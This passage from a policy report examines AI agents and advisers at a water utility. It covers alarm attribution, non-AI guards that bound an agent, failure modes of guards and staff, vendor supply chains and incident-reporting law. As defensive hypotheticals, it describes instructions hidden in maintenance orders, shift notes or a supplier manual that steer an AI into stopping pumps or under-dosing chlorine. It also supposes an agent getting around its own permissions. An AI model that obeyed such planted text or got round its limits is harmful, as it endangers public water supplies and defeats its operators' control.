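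Mishra and colleagues also tried the method on an operating blast furnace with over 100 sensors, in partnership with the engineering firm Paul Wurth. They report that it consistently found the sensors in which they had planted faults, and that experts agreed with its results on past anomalies. The results are encouraging, but outsiders can't check them because the furnace data is confidential.

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested attribution on 156 manipulations, many more than earlier studies had used. For every detector, the sensor or actuator with the largest prediction error was the manipulated one in under 40% of detected attacks. Earlier work had reported that the manipulated component was among the top few candidates 80% of the time, but had tested only ten attacks.

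A large error often appears downstream of its cause. If someone falsifies a level gauge's readings, the PLC runs a pump too long, and the pressure and flow readings then look abnormal too. One remedy is to give the method a causal model, a map of which parts of the plant affect which others. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports much better results with this approach on the SWaT data. In one attack that spread through several stages of the plant, the method traced the chain of effects with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for the best alternative.

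The causal map has to be right, though. In *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, Toshiba researchers Takada and Shingaki (2026) present a method that separates a change in how a part responds to its inputs from a change in outside disturbances. At the water utility, the first might be a worn pump that delivers less water at the same speed, and the second a hot day that raises demand. The separation matters because opposite effects at the same point can cancel out and hide the cause. Takada and Shingaki caution that the causal reading can fail if an unrecorded factor affects several sensors at once, or if a sensor's readings change meaning between normal operation and the incident. Old pipe networks with incomplete drawings probably have both problems.

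Explanations can also go out of date even if the model does not. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked a fixed anomaly detector as its input data shifted, and concluded that operators need to monitor detection performance and explanation accuracy separately. A utility that checks only whether the pressure model still finds leaks could be showing its staff explanations that no longer match the model's decisions.

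When a detector misses an attack, there is no alarm to explain. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) proposes controlled comparisons to find out whether the detector's model of normal operation was outdated, the attack barely stood out, or the alarm threshold was badly set. Whether a new model helps may depend on which data serves as the normal reference. In the paper's case study of one detector, the same kind of model change lowered a measure of ranking quality from 0.573 to 0.452 with one reference and raised it to 0.593 with another.

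Language models' plain-English explanations are convenient but unreliable. If staff ask the dosing adviser why it recommended a lower dose, its reply is also generated text and may cite a real lab result that had little influence on the recommendation.

CISA and its co-authors say it is an open question whether explainability tools are adequate for OT. Judging by the evidence from SWaT, general-purpose attribution is not adequate, but specialised methods are useful for deciding where to look first. Subhash Lakshminarayana, a control-systems researcher at the University of Warwick, told Communications of the ACM that the lack of explanations remains "a major barrier" to using machine-learning detectors in real systems, although he expects these detectors to replace older methods.

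Some of the opacity is avoidable. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a German project with Carnegie Mellon University, describes a detector that learns only relationships between parts of the plant that are physically connected. It performs about as well as the leading alternatives with fewer parameters. When two products are similarly accurate, an operator has a good reason to prefer the one that engineers can inspect.

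### Investigating a model after a failure

Investigators have more time and data than the staff who receive an alarm. Fung and colleagues found that attribution worked much better when it used readings from the start of an attack instead of the moment of detection. With one type of detector and one attribution method, the manipulated part's average ranking improved from the top 25% of candidates to the top 11%. Staff responding to an attack don't know when it started, but investigators can often work this out later from the historian's records.

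They can also rerun the decision. If the utility has kept the pump agent's files, prompts and inputs, an engineer can give it the same maintenance order and tank levels to see whether it stops the pumps again, then remove the comment from the order and repeat the test. If the agent stops the pumps in 19 of 20 runs with the comment and in none without it, the comment caused the shutdown for all practical purposes, even though nobody can explain what happened inside the model.

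Investigators treat human error in a similar way. When a member of staff presses the wrong button, they can't trace the decision through the person's neurons, but they can still investigate the accident by looking at what the person saw, what the training covered and whether others would make the same mistake.

Reruns are less useful if the dosing adviser's supplier has withdrawn the version that gave the bad advice, because a rerun on its replacement proves very little. They also take more work if several causes acted together, because there are many combinations to test. The argument from opacity is therefore mostly wrong about models whose files the operator keeps, but closer to right about hosted models.

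### Limiting a model without explaining it

The main counterargument is that an operator can limit what a component does without understanding why. TR 5469 lists this approach, in which a non-AI safety function protects AI-controlled equipment, as one of three ways AI and functional safety relate. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a proposal for part of TR 5469's successor, includes the same arrangement.

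A guard for one of the utility's tanks illustrates how this works. The tank overflows at 5.0 metres. With every inlet pump at full speed, the water rises by at most 0.5 metres per minute. The guard needs one minute to detect a high level and bring the pumps to a stop, and its gauge may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. The guard has to take over when:

level + fastest rise × response time + sensor error = overflow height

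level + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 5.0

level = 4.4 metres

When the gauge shows 4.4 metres, the true level could already be 4.5. The water may rise another 0.5 metres before the pumps stop, which would bring it exactly to the rim, so a careful engineer would add some margin.

This calculation doesn't involve the pump agent. As long as the agent can't override the guard, the tank won't overflow, whether the agent is working well, has drifted or is following instructions that someone hid in a maintenance order. An assessor can check the guard line by line, as with any other safety function, and the agent needs no SIL of its own for this hazard.

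The agent doesn't lose much freedom either. A conventional program might stop the pump at four metres, so the agent can use 0.4 metres more of the tank than the old controls did. But if the pumps took two minutes to stop, the guard would have to act at 3.9 metres and would interfere with normal operation.

The utility also has to keep these numbers current. If it installs another inlet pump and the fastest rise increases to 0.8 metres per minute, the guard has to act at 4.1 metres. With the old setting, the water could reach 4.4 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 5.3 metres and overflow into the street. The utility therefore has to recalculate the guard's setting whenever it changes the pumps, even if the AI stays the same.

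Car makers use a similar division. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes AI models as coming under a newer standard, ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional parts stay under the established safety standard, ISO 26262. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor that enforces explicit limits on an AI component and switches the vehicle to a safe state if the component fails. It argues that this gives engineers a workable route to certification. The comparison with infrastructure is imperfect because a car can usually pull over, but a waterworks can't stop supplying a town for long.

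US government guidance may move in the same direction. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST concept note, lists predictable behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation among infrastructure's needs, and gives robots with "deterministic fail-safe controllers" as an example. A guard provides fail-safe operation but does not make the model explainable.

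This approach fits poorly with the expectation of CISA and its co-authors that, as operators gain experience, safety thresholds can shift from fixed settings to anomaly detection that recognises more sophisticated faults. Anomaly detection is fine as an additional layer, but if a learned detector replaced the 4.4-metre limit, the utility would have to justify the detector with the same incomplete evidence it has for the agent.

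The AI's quality still matters when a guard is in place. Suppose the guard has an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing each time it is needed. An agent that pushes the tank to 4.4 metres once a year would then cause one overflow per century on average, while one that does so every month would cause one about every eight years. Staff should therefore investigate each intervention by the guard as a fault, even when the guard prevents an overflow.

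### Where a guard fails

The guard depends on its gauge. The 0.1 metres allowed for sensor error is enough for a working gauge, but if the gauge sticks at 3.8 metres while the tank fills, the guard never acts. If the guard and the agent share the gauge, a single fault, or a single attacker who falsifies its readings, gives both the wrong level. A float switch wired directly to the pump controls is an inexpensive way to reduce this risk because it works on a different principle and doesn't use the network.

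A guard covers only the dangers that somebody identified in the hazard analysis and found a way to measure. An agent that looks for unusual ways to save money is fairly likely to find one that creates a danger nobody considered. For example, the pump agent might save money by leaving one tank nearly full for a week and supplying the town from the others. The water in the full tank would gradually lose its chlorine, and bacteria could grow, while every level and pressure reading stayed normal.

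Measured hazards can also develop too fast for sensors to record. A pressure surge may pass through a pipe within seconds, so a gauge that reports once a minute will usually miss it. The PLC prevents most surges by limiting how quickly the pumps change speed, but engineers set that limit from knowledge of the pipes, not from the readings.

A model's recommendation can be wrong and still fall within the permitted limits. Suppose a guard allows the dosing pump to add between 0.5 and 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre. After a storm the water needs 1.5, but the dosing adviser recommends 0.6. The guard accepts this dose because the range includes 0.6, which would be correct on a clear winter day. A narrower range would catch this error but would also block correct doses in unusual weather. An analyser that measures the chlorine left in the treated water would help more, because it checks the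 result of the dose.

A guard that blocks commands doesn't help when a model fails to give a warning. If the pressure model doesn't flag a burst main, the guard has no command to block, and staff have only their ordinary alarms.

Finally, the guard needs a safe action to take. Stopping the inlet pumps prevents an overflow, but if those pumps also supply a hospital directly, stopping them creates another danger. Engineers can usually resolve such conflicts for a few tanks. On a power grid, where disconnecting one line may overload another, there may be no simple rule that is safe in every situation, so the case for accepting an opaque agent is weaker.

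### Plant staff as a check

Plant staff have to handle much of what a guard can't. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), recovery from safety-related alarms usually isn't automated because the possible causes vary widely. The study aims to predict whether control-room staff will respond to an alarm correctly, using alarm counts, response times and similar data, which implies that they sometimes don't.

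Rare events make the job harder. Suppose the utility uses the pressure model to detect burst mains and has it score one reading per minute, or 525,600 a year. Four of those readings mark the start of a real burst. The model detects 95% of bursts and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of normal readings. In a year it produces:

- real alarms: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8
- false alarms: 525,596 × 0.001 ≈ 526

Only 3.8 of the 529.4 alarms, or about 0.7%, are real. The figure was 9% in the earlier leak example because leaks are much more common than bursts, even though the false-alarm rate there was ten times higher. Staff would receive about ten false alarms a week and a real one roughly every three months, so anyone who learned from experience would ignore the alarms.

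For half of the alarms to be real, the model could raise only one false alarm in about 138,000 normal readings. An easier fix is to require two suspicious readings in a row. If errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every two years, and the model would still detect 90% of bursts. But errors in a plant are rarely independent. When firefighters open a hydrant, the pressure stays low for many minutes, and the model would probably be wrong about every reading in that time. Giving the model a schedule of planned hydrant use, or checking alarms against a nearby flow meter, would remove some of these false alarms.

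The dosing adviser creates the opposite risk. After 200 days of good advice, staff have little reason to check it on day 201. CISA and its co-authors warn that people who rely too much on AI may miss safety-related information when the AI misses it, and may misread the AI's output. An explanation may not help much, because a plausible reason for a wrong dose can make staff more likely to accept it.

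The agencies also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They give no measurements of how quickly this happens in plants, but staff might get little practice. Suppose the pump agent runs the pumps all year except for two days, when one shift each day practises manual control. With five shifts taking turns, each would practise once every two and a half years. Someone who joined after the agent arrived could face their first real failure without ever having run the pumps by hand.

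Even skilled staff may not have time to stop a fast failure. If an alarm sounds when the tank passes four metres and the water is rising at half a metre per minute, staff have two minutes to notice the alarm, decide that the agent is wrong and stop the pumps before the tank overflows. That might be enough on a quiet night, but not when three other alarms are sounding. Human supervision adds little protection against an overflow that fast, and a guard is clearly better.

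Human checks work best on slow problems that staff can measure themselves. A wrong chlorine dose takes time to reach the town, and a hand-held test of the treated water takes a few minutes. Staff can do the test without understanding the AI dosing adviser, and doing it every day keeps them in practice for when the adviser is offline.

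## Vendors, hosted models and supply chains

A chlorine test can show a water utility that a dose was wrong, but it can't show whether the AI system that recommended the dose gave other utilities the same advice, or whether someone recently changed the system's model. Only companies further up the supply chain can know that, and the utility has a contract with just one of them.

### Who can change the dosing adviser

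The model developer collects training data from many sources and trains the language model, which a cloud company hosts. The software vendor adds prompts, manuals and a screen for plant staff. An integrator then connects the adviser to the utility's historian.

| Link | How it can change the advice | What it can see | What it must tell the next link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Altering text before the developer collects it | Almost nothing about the model | Usually nothing |
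| Model developer | Retraining, replacing or withdrawing the model | Failures across many products, but no town's chlorine level | The model's capabilities and limits, under the AI Act; otherwise whatever its contracts require |
| Cloud company | Changing the machines or software that run the model | Outages and break-ins, but rarely wrong answers | Serious incidents likely to disrupt its service, where appropriate, under NIS2 |
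| Software vendor | Rewriting prompts or switching models | Complaints from all its customers | Certain security problems, if it sold a product under the Cyber Resilience Act; otherwise whatever its contract requires |
| Integrator | Connecting the wrong sensor or mixing up units | Faults in the connections, while it is on site | Whatever its contract requires |
| Utility | Supplying wrong readings or notes | The chlorine in its own water | Its duties run to authorities and customers |

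A utility can monitor its water but sees little of how the AI adviser's model behaves, and the companies that can change the model have no view of the water. Suppose the adviser recommends a dangerous dose once in 50,000 times. A utility that asks for four recommendations a day gets 1,460 a year, so it would see this error about once in 34 years. Across 300 such customers, a vendor would have about nine cases a year. The vendor could spot a pattern much more easily, but only if utilities report the bad advice that their staff caught.

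Guidance co-written by CISA advises operators to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator, much as cloud customers divide security duties with their provider. This is good advice, but a utility can't agree on roles with a model developer it has never dealt with.

### Where the existing supply-chain rules stop

NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, applies to medium- and high-impact grid systems. Operators need a written plan for assessing the risks of what they buy, and a senior manager has to approve it at least every 15 months. Their purchasing process must address six things:

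- notice from the vendor of incidents that put the operator at risk
- a coordinated response to those incidents
- notice when a vendor's employee should lose access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software and patches are genuine and intact
- controls on the vendor's remote access

CIP-013 binds the operator, not the vendor. It explicitly excludes the actual contract terms and the vendor's compliance with them. An operator can therefore ask a vendor for notice of incidents, fail to get it, and still comply if it followed its plan.

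The standard also covers only direct suppliers. NERC describes a vendor as a company that the operator or an affiliate contracts with. If a grid control centre used something like the dosing adviser, the software company would be a vendor but the model developer wouldn't. The list of six covers only security, so a vendor that learned its adviser gives poor advice in hot weather would have no incident or vulnerability to disclose.

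Two parts of IEC 62443 apply to suppliers. Part 4-1 covers how a manufacturer develops a product, from design and testing to handling flaws and informing users. Part 2-4 covers integrators and maintenance firms, including their staff, remote access, patching and backups. Both are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

Part 4-1 requires a manufacturer to manage the security risks of all bought-in components. But the manufacturer has to ensure that a supplier follows the full development process only if the supplier made the component specifically for that manufacturer and the component can affect security. A general-purpose language model isn't made for one manufacturer, so the dosing adviser's vendor could meet the standard without knowing much about how the developer trained the model.

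### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 puts duties directly on manufacturers, so a utility benefits without having to negotiate for them. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, check the components they buy in, test the product regularly and fix its vulnerabilities during a support period.

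Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the minimum support period as five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's summary of the European Commission's guidance of 27 July, says that products with a longer expected life need longer support. That could mean 15 or 20 years for a pump controller. No language model has been on sale for that long, so a vendor that builds one into such equipment will probably have to replace the model several times.

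Manufacturers can't simply pass their unsolved security problems on to customers. In SCHUTZWERK's example, a note telling customers to use a product only in trusted networks doesn't replace authentication on the product's control interface. This restriction should help small utilities in particular, because they are the least able to add the missing protection themselves.

An integrator that assembles bought-in parts into a new product and sells it under its own name also becomes a manufacturer, responsible for the whole product, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

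The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security. After becoming aware of either, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, and the one on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Reports go through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which matters more to the utility than the reports to authorities.

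According to SCHUTZWERK, the reporting period begins once an initial assessment has established the facts with reasonable certainty. A published attack method doesn't trigger the reporting duty if nobody has been seen using it. The duty covers products already in the field, including those whose support has ended. Other duties apply to products sold before December 2027 only after a substantial modification. Addleshaw Goddard notes that even a security update can count as a substantial modification if it brings risks the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, for instance by materially changing data flows. Moving an adviser from an on-site model to a hosted one might well count too.

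Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a shift note that makes the adviser recommend too little chlorine. If the adviser is a product under the Act, this looks like an exploited vulnerability, which the vendor has to report. If the adviser gives the same advice without an attack, the vendor probably has nothing to report, because the product's security is unaffected.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a bought-in component only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If attackers trick a language model through a travel company's chatbot, the vendor of a water utility's AI adviser that uses the same model does not have to report the flaw. This spares the authorities hundreds of reports about one flaw, but a utility may learn of the flaw only after an attack on a water product.

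### When a hosted model counts as part of a product

Software that a customer only reaches over a network isn't a product under the Act. The customer has to install it or otherwise run it on its own side. However, a product includes its "remote data processing", so some cloud software comes in with it. In SCHUTZWERK's summary of the final guidance, the remote software has to meet three conditions:

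1. It processes data at a distance.
2. Without it, the product couldn't perform one of its functions, even a minor one.
3. The manufacturer designed and developed it, or somebody else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

A vendor's own program counts no matter who owns the computers it runs on. A manual alternative doesn't automatically exclude a function either, so the vendor can't rely on arguing that staff could work out the dose themselves.

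The third condition decides most cases involving language models. According to Sorena, a compliance website, the March draft of the guidance limited "under the manufacturer's responsibility" to software built solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications. A general-purpose service from another company normally fails that test. *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), a position paper from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, had argued for the same limit.

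| How the vendor supplies the dosing adviser | Likely result under the Act |
|---|---|
| Staff use it only in a web browser | Outside, unless it supports a function of another product, such as the SCADA software |
| An installed program uses the vendor's cloud service and a rented general-purpose model | Program and cloud service in; the model is an outside dependency |
| The same, but with a model built solely for the vendor | All in |
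| The model comes with the program and runs on the utility's server | All in |

A model that the vendor has fine-tuned falls between the second and third rows, since the vendor developed only part of it. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act, which might settle such cases. The July guidance isn't binding.

The dosing adviser most likely belongs in the second row. Its vendor has to assess the rented model as a security risk, but the Act gives the model's developer no duties for the vendor's product. A reasonable argument for this boundary is that a developer with thousands of business customers can't know which of them sets chlorine doses. But only the developer can repair the model itself.

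The first row is harder to defend because the same adviser, with the same model and the same effect on the water, falls outside the Act if the vendor replaces the installed program with a web page. NIS2 may still apply to the vendor as a cloud provider, but the utility loses the guaranteed support period, which is one reason to prefer the installed version.

### What a bill of materials shows

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep one in their technical documentation. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner agencies, recommends recording each component's name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, digital fingerprint and dependencies. Where information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld.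 If researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a utility with SBOMs can look up which of its products contain it instead of asking every vendor.

For AI, the agencies refer readers to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which published its own minimum elements on 12 May. They comprise 50 entries in seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. Here is how the dosing adviser's vendor might fill in a few of them:

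| Entry | For the dosing adviser |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version the vendor requests from the developer |
| Model fingerprint | "Unknown", because the vendor has no access to the files |
| Model description | Intended uses and known weaknesses, copied from the developer |
| Origin of the training data | Probably withheld by the developer |
| Data flow | Readings and shift notes go to the vendor's service, then to the model |

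The G7 list has no separate entry for where a model is hosted, although its entries on data flow and infrastructure may hint at it. CISA's joint guidance tells operators to ask vendors where the model is hosted, so the utility needs to ask this separately.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency*, an Institute for Security and Technology memo, that the G7 elements are hard to call a minimum because they are voluntary. They also consider some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They point out that many of the largest developers treat the origin of their training data as a trade secret, so the training-data entry will often be empty for the most widely used models. They would keep the entry anyway and record the gap. That seems right, since a buyer comparing two products learns something from what each supplier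 refuses to disclose.

Even a complete list describes only what a system contains, so it can't show how the system behaves, such as whether the adviser recommends the right dose after a storm. None of the 50 entries is specifically for the vendor's prompt, so two advisers with identical lists could give different advice. The G7 group considered an entry for how autonomously a system makes decisions but left it out, so a list may not show whether the pump agent is allowed to change pump speeds or only to recommend them.

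The lists are also hard to keep current. CISA and its partners want a new one for every software version, but acknowledge that cloud software changes so often that this could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. A small utility may not have the tools to read even one list.

Friedman and Leiserson's more modest idea would suit it better. A contract or regulation would require the vendor to know what is in its product and to answer specific questions about it, such as "Does the adviser use the model with the flaw announced this morning?" They admit that the customer would have to trust the vendor's records without seeing them.

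### Which contract terms a small utility can get

CISA and its co-authors list several terms that operators should seek from vendors. Little published evidence shows how often small utilities obtain them, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on what each term would cost the vendor.

| Term | What it means for the dosing adviser | Chances for a small utility |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of improper advice | The vendor warns customers if it finds signs that the adviser can recommend wrong doses | Fair: one warning can go to everyone, but the vendor may fear liability |
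| An off switch | The utility decides when the AI features run | Good for a separate tool, worse for AI built into SCADA software |
| On-site operation | The adviser works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud | Poor, unless the vendor can use a model whose files it may install |
| Limits on data use | The vendor may not train models on plant data, and the contract fixes where the data goes and how the vendor protects it | Good: many suppliers already offer business customers similar terms |
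| Details of the AI and its supply chain | The vendor names the model and where it runs | Fair: the vendor can pass on only what it knows |

Notice of improper advice is probably the most valuable contract term because it applies even when there has been no attack. Neither CIP-013 nor the Cyber Resilience Act clearly requires a vendor to warn customers that a model simply gives bad advice. But the vendor can promise only to forward the developer's warnings, and the developer may not send any. A utility could at least ask its vendor to seek the same notice in the vendor's contract with the developer, along with longer notice of model withdrawals, which could otherwise fall between two change windows.

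The utility should test the AI off switch during a quiet period, before relying on it. Turning off the dosing adviser should leave everything else running, but in a SCADA product with built-in AI, the same switch might also remove the alarm summaries that staff have come to use.

The agencies warn that a foreign supplier may have to obey its government even when this harms the customer, and contractual limits on data use cannot change that. The surest protection is to send the supplier less data. The adviser needs water-quality readings and lab results, but not the network diagrams or the location of every valve.

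Small utilities have weak bargaining power, so they will probably struggle to get anything that requires new engineering, such as on-site operation. They should do better with terms that require only some paperwork from the vendor. It would help to ask before signing, buy jointly with neighbouring utilities, or copy a clause that a larger customer has already won. If a vendor with 300 customers already warns one big utility about bad advice, it has little reason to refuse the same warning to the other 299.

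### Dependence on the same few developers

Two utilities can choose different vendors and still depend on the same model. Suppose each has a hosted adviser that is unavailable on one random day a year. The chance that both advisers are down on a particular day is about 1 in 133,000 (1/365 × 1/365) if the outages are independent, but 1 in 365 if every outage comes from a model they share.

An outage of a shared model hardly matters to two utilities that can dose by hand. It matters more if they plan to help each other in an emergency, because each utility's experienced staff will be busy with the same problem. Wrong advice is worse than an outage because both utilities may fail to notice it. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a chemical supplier's manual and reach every utility that loads the manual into its AI adviser. The instruction is more likely to work on all the advisers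 if they use the same model.

The case against shared models is weaker than these examples suggest. A large developer can probably afford better security than a small one, and it learns about flaws from many more users. An obscure model isn't safe just because few people use it. A utility that avoided popular models to reduce shared risk might end up with a worse model.

Buying a second adviser as a backup makes sense only if it uses a different model. The G7 entries for a model's producer and its parent models could reveal a hidden overlap, and Friedman and Leiserson mention that these lists can be used to spot such concentrations. But a printed dosing table and a test kit are cheaper than a second adviser and don't share its faults.

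### Running in isolation

In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, which encourages operators to prepare for a crisis in which outside connections fail or become dangerous. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) passed the advice on to US water utilities. The advice covers isolation and recovery. Isolation means deliberately disconnecting from outside companies and working without reliable internet, telephones or vendors, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Recovery means restoring compromised systems while still cut off.

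According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, operators should assume in their planning that they can't trust their vendors and service providers and that attackers already have a foothold in the plant's network. SecurityWeek reports that essential services should be able to continue under these conditions for weeks or even months.

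The utility would lose the dosing adviser immediately, because it would cut the connection itself. Ordinary reliability guarantees don't help with an outage this long. A cloud service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year, while 60 days of isolation last 1,440 hours. The utility also couldn't restore the adviser from a backup, because it never had the model's files.

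A water utility that loses its connection to a hosted AI adviser can still dose chlorine if the dosing tables, manuals and lab procedures are stored at the works, not just in the adviser's cloud folder, and enough staff know how to use them. When the connection returns, staff should repeat the test questions with known answers before trusting the adviser again, because the vendor may have changed the model or been attacked in the meantime.

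Running AI on site reduces its dependence on outside services but does not always remove it. The pump agent runs on a server at the works, but it reads electricity prices from outside, and its demand forecast may need weather data. With stale prices, it could keep pumping at hours that are no longer the cheapest. It may also stop if its software has to renew a licence over the internet. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's summary, includes licensing servers among the dependencies that operators should look for in their recovery procedures. The pressure model would probably be least affected, because it reads the utility's own gauges and, at the rate of drift assumed earlier, would lose only about two percentage points of its detection rate in two months.

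The cheapest way to find such dependencies is to disconnect the AI components from external networks for a week in a quiet season and record what stops working. A week is too short to reveal a licence that renews every 30 days, so the utility should also get each vendor's renewal interval in writing.

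## Which AI failures count as reportable incidents

Suppose the pump agent's licence expires one night and the agent stops. Nobody has attacked the utility, and plant staff run the pumps by hand until the vendor renews the licence. This is an incident in the everyday sense, but the utility would probably not have to report it to anyone, because American security rules apply to intrusions, the EU's infrastructure rules to loss of service, and definitions written for AI to harm.

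### What each definition turns on

The power grid wording below comes from NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) quotes or summarises the last four definitions. CER is the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The OECD offers its definitions as a shared vocabulary, so they do not require anyone to report incidents.

| Definition | Key words | What it turns on | If staff catch the problem in time |
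|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" | An intruder, plus a substantial effect | Usually not reportable |
| CIP-008 (North American grid) | "a malicious act or suspicious event" | An intruder, or the suspicion of one | Attempts can count |
| NIS2 (EU) | "has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption" | Loss of data or service | Sometimes reportable |
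| CER (EU) | Significant disruption of an essential service, or the potential for it | Loss of service | Sometimes reportable |
| AI Act, "serious incident" (EU) | A malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm | Harm | Not reportable |
| OECD, "AI incident" | "development, use or malfunction" of AI that leads to harm | Harm | A separate category, "AI hazard" |

### Whether an American report needs an intruder

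The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is meant to become the main US reporting law for all kinds of infrastructure, including water. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

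The U.S. Code (2024) defines an incident as something that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," a computer system or the information on it. For CIRCIA, Congress removed events that are only imminent. CISA narrowed the duty further in its proposed rule of April 2024, under which operators report only "substantial" incidents. These have at least one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
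- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operations
- a disruption of the operator's ability to do business, run industrial processes or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud company, service provider or supply chain

Ransomware that locks an operator out of its control system would qualify, but a public website outage of a few minutes normally would not. An incident can affect safety before anyone gets hurt. CISA's examples include an incident that significantly raises the chance of releasing a hazardous material used in water purification (chlorine, at the fictional utility).

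To be reportable, the event must also have happened "without lawful authority". CISA says an operator that knows the cause for certain has to report only if somebody acted without that authority. A model that simply fails is therefore outside the rule once the operator knows what happened. The proposed definition covers incidents "regardless of cause", but that phrase applies only to events that already count as cyber incidents, and the causes CISA lists are all attacks or compromises.

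Before then, the operator must report if it has a "reasonable belief" that someone acted without authority. Ruling out an attack may take hours for a PLC but days for an opaque model like the pump agent, so the utility is more likely to have to report the agent's failure, which it understands less well.

Vendors' mistakes are mostly excluded. CISA's example is a service provider that works within its contract but accidentally misconfigures a device and causes an outage. A bad update that the pump agent's vendor installed at the utility's request would be similar. A silent update to the dosing adviser is probably excluded too. The utility didn't request it, but CISA accepts a request from the owner of the affected system, even if the damage occurs at a customer, and the vendor or the developer presumably authorised the change to its own model.

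This exclusion would be largely unnecessary if "without lawful authority" already ruled out every accident, so the phrase may cover slightly more than intruders. A court could plausibly decide either way about an AI agent that found a way around its own permissions, because nobody authorised what it did but nobody broke in. CISA's explanation of the definition doesn't mention AI agents.

CISA cannot add ordinary malfunctions to the final rule because the wording Congress put in the statute excludes them. Industry is pushing for a still narrower rule. In February 2026 CISA asked for examples of incidents that should not count as substantial, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). At the town halls that followed in June, several participants warned that the proposed definition would bring the agency too many low-value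 reports. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) report in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that CISA did not commit to any change. The final text was still not public in October, as Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so the definition of "substantial" may still differ from the proposal.

### Suspicious events on the grid

The grid standard CIP-008 is a little broader because it covers suspicious events as well as malicious ones. Such an event counts if it disrupts a protected system, or if it compromises the security perimeter or access controls around a medium- or high-impact one. Attempts to do either are also cyber security incidents, and *Cyber Security Incidents*, a Texas RE note by Georgoulis, includes them among the events operators have to report.

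The definition does not say what makes an event suspicious. If an AI agent in a control centre opened a circuit breaker for no apparent reason, one operator might report a suspicious event and another might log a software fault. Once both knew that the agent had misjudged the load, neither would have to report it under CIP-008, even if customers had lost power. A large blackout requires separate emergency reports whatever its cause, but those cover the outage rather than the software that caused it.

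The revised grid definitions add shared computing infrastructure to the systems that count, but they keep the words "malicious act or suspicious event".

### Loss of service under NIS2 and CER

NIS2 defines an incident as an event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that run on computer systems, whether or not an attacker caused it. Operators have to report an incident if it is significant, meaning it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people.

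An outage fits this definition easily because the service is no longer available. A wrong answer from a working model fits less well, and the directive doesn't settle whether it counts. Integrity normally means freedom from tampering, and nobody has tampered with a pressure model that drifts. The utility could reasonably argue that its data and systems are intact and the model is just inaccurate. A regulator could answer that a leak-detection service that no longer detects leaks has lost its integrity in any sense that matters to the public.

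CER avoids the problem by basing reporting on disruption to the essential service. If a large part of the town loses its water, the incident is reportable whether the cause is a flood, a strike or a faulty model. But CER leaves matters covered by NIS2 to that directive, so an operator may first have to decide whether an AI malfunction is a cybersecurity matter. CER also doesn't cover serious AI failures that leave the water supply unaffected.

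### Harm under the AI Act and the OECD definitions

The AI Act expressly includes malfunctions. The duty in the EU AI Act's *Article 73* falls on providers of high-risk systems, normally the vendors. They must report a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
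- a breach of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

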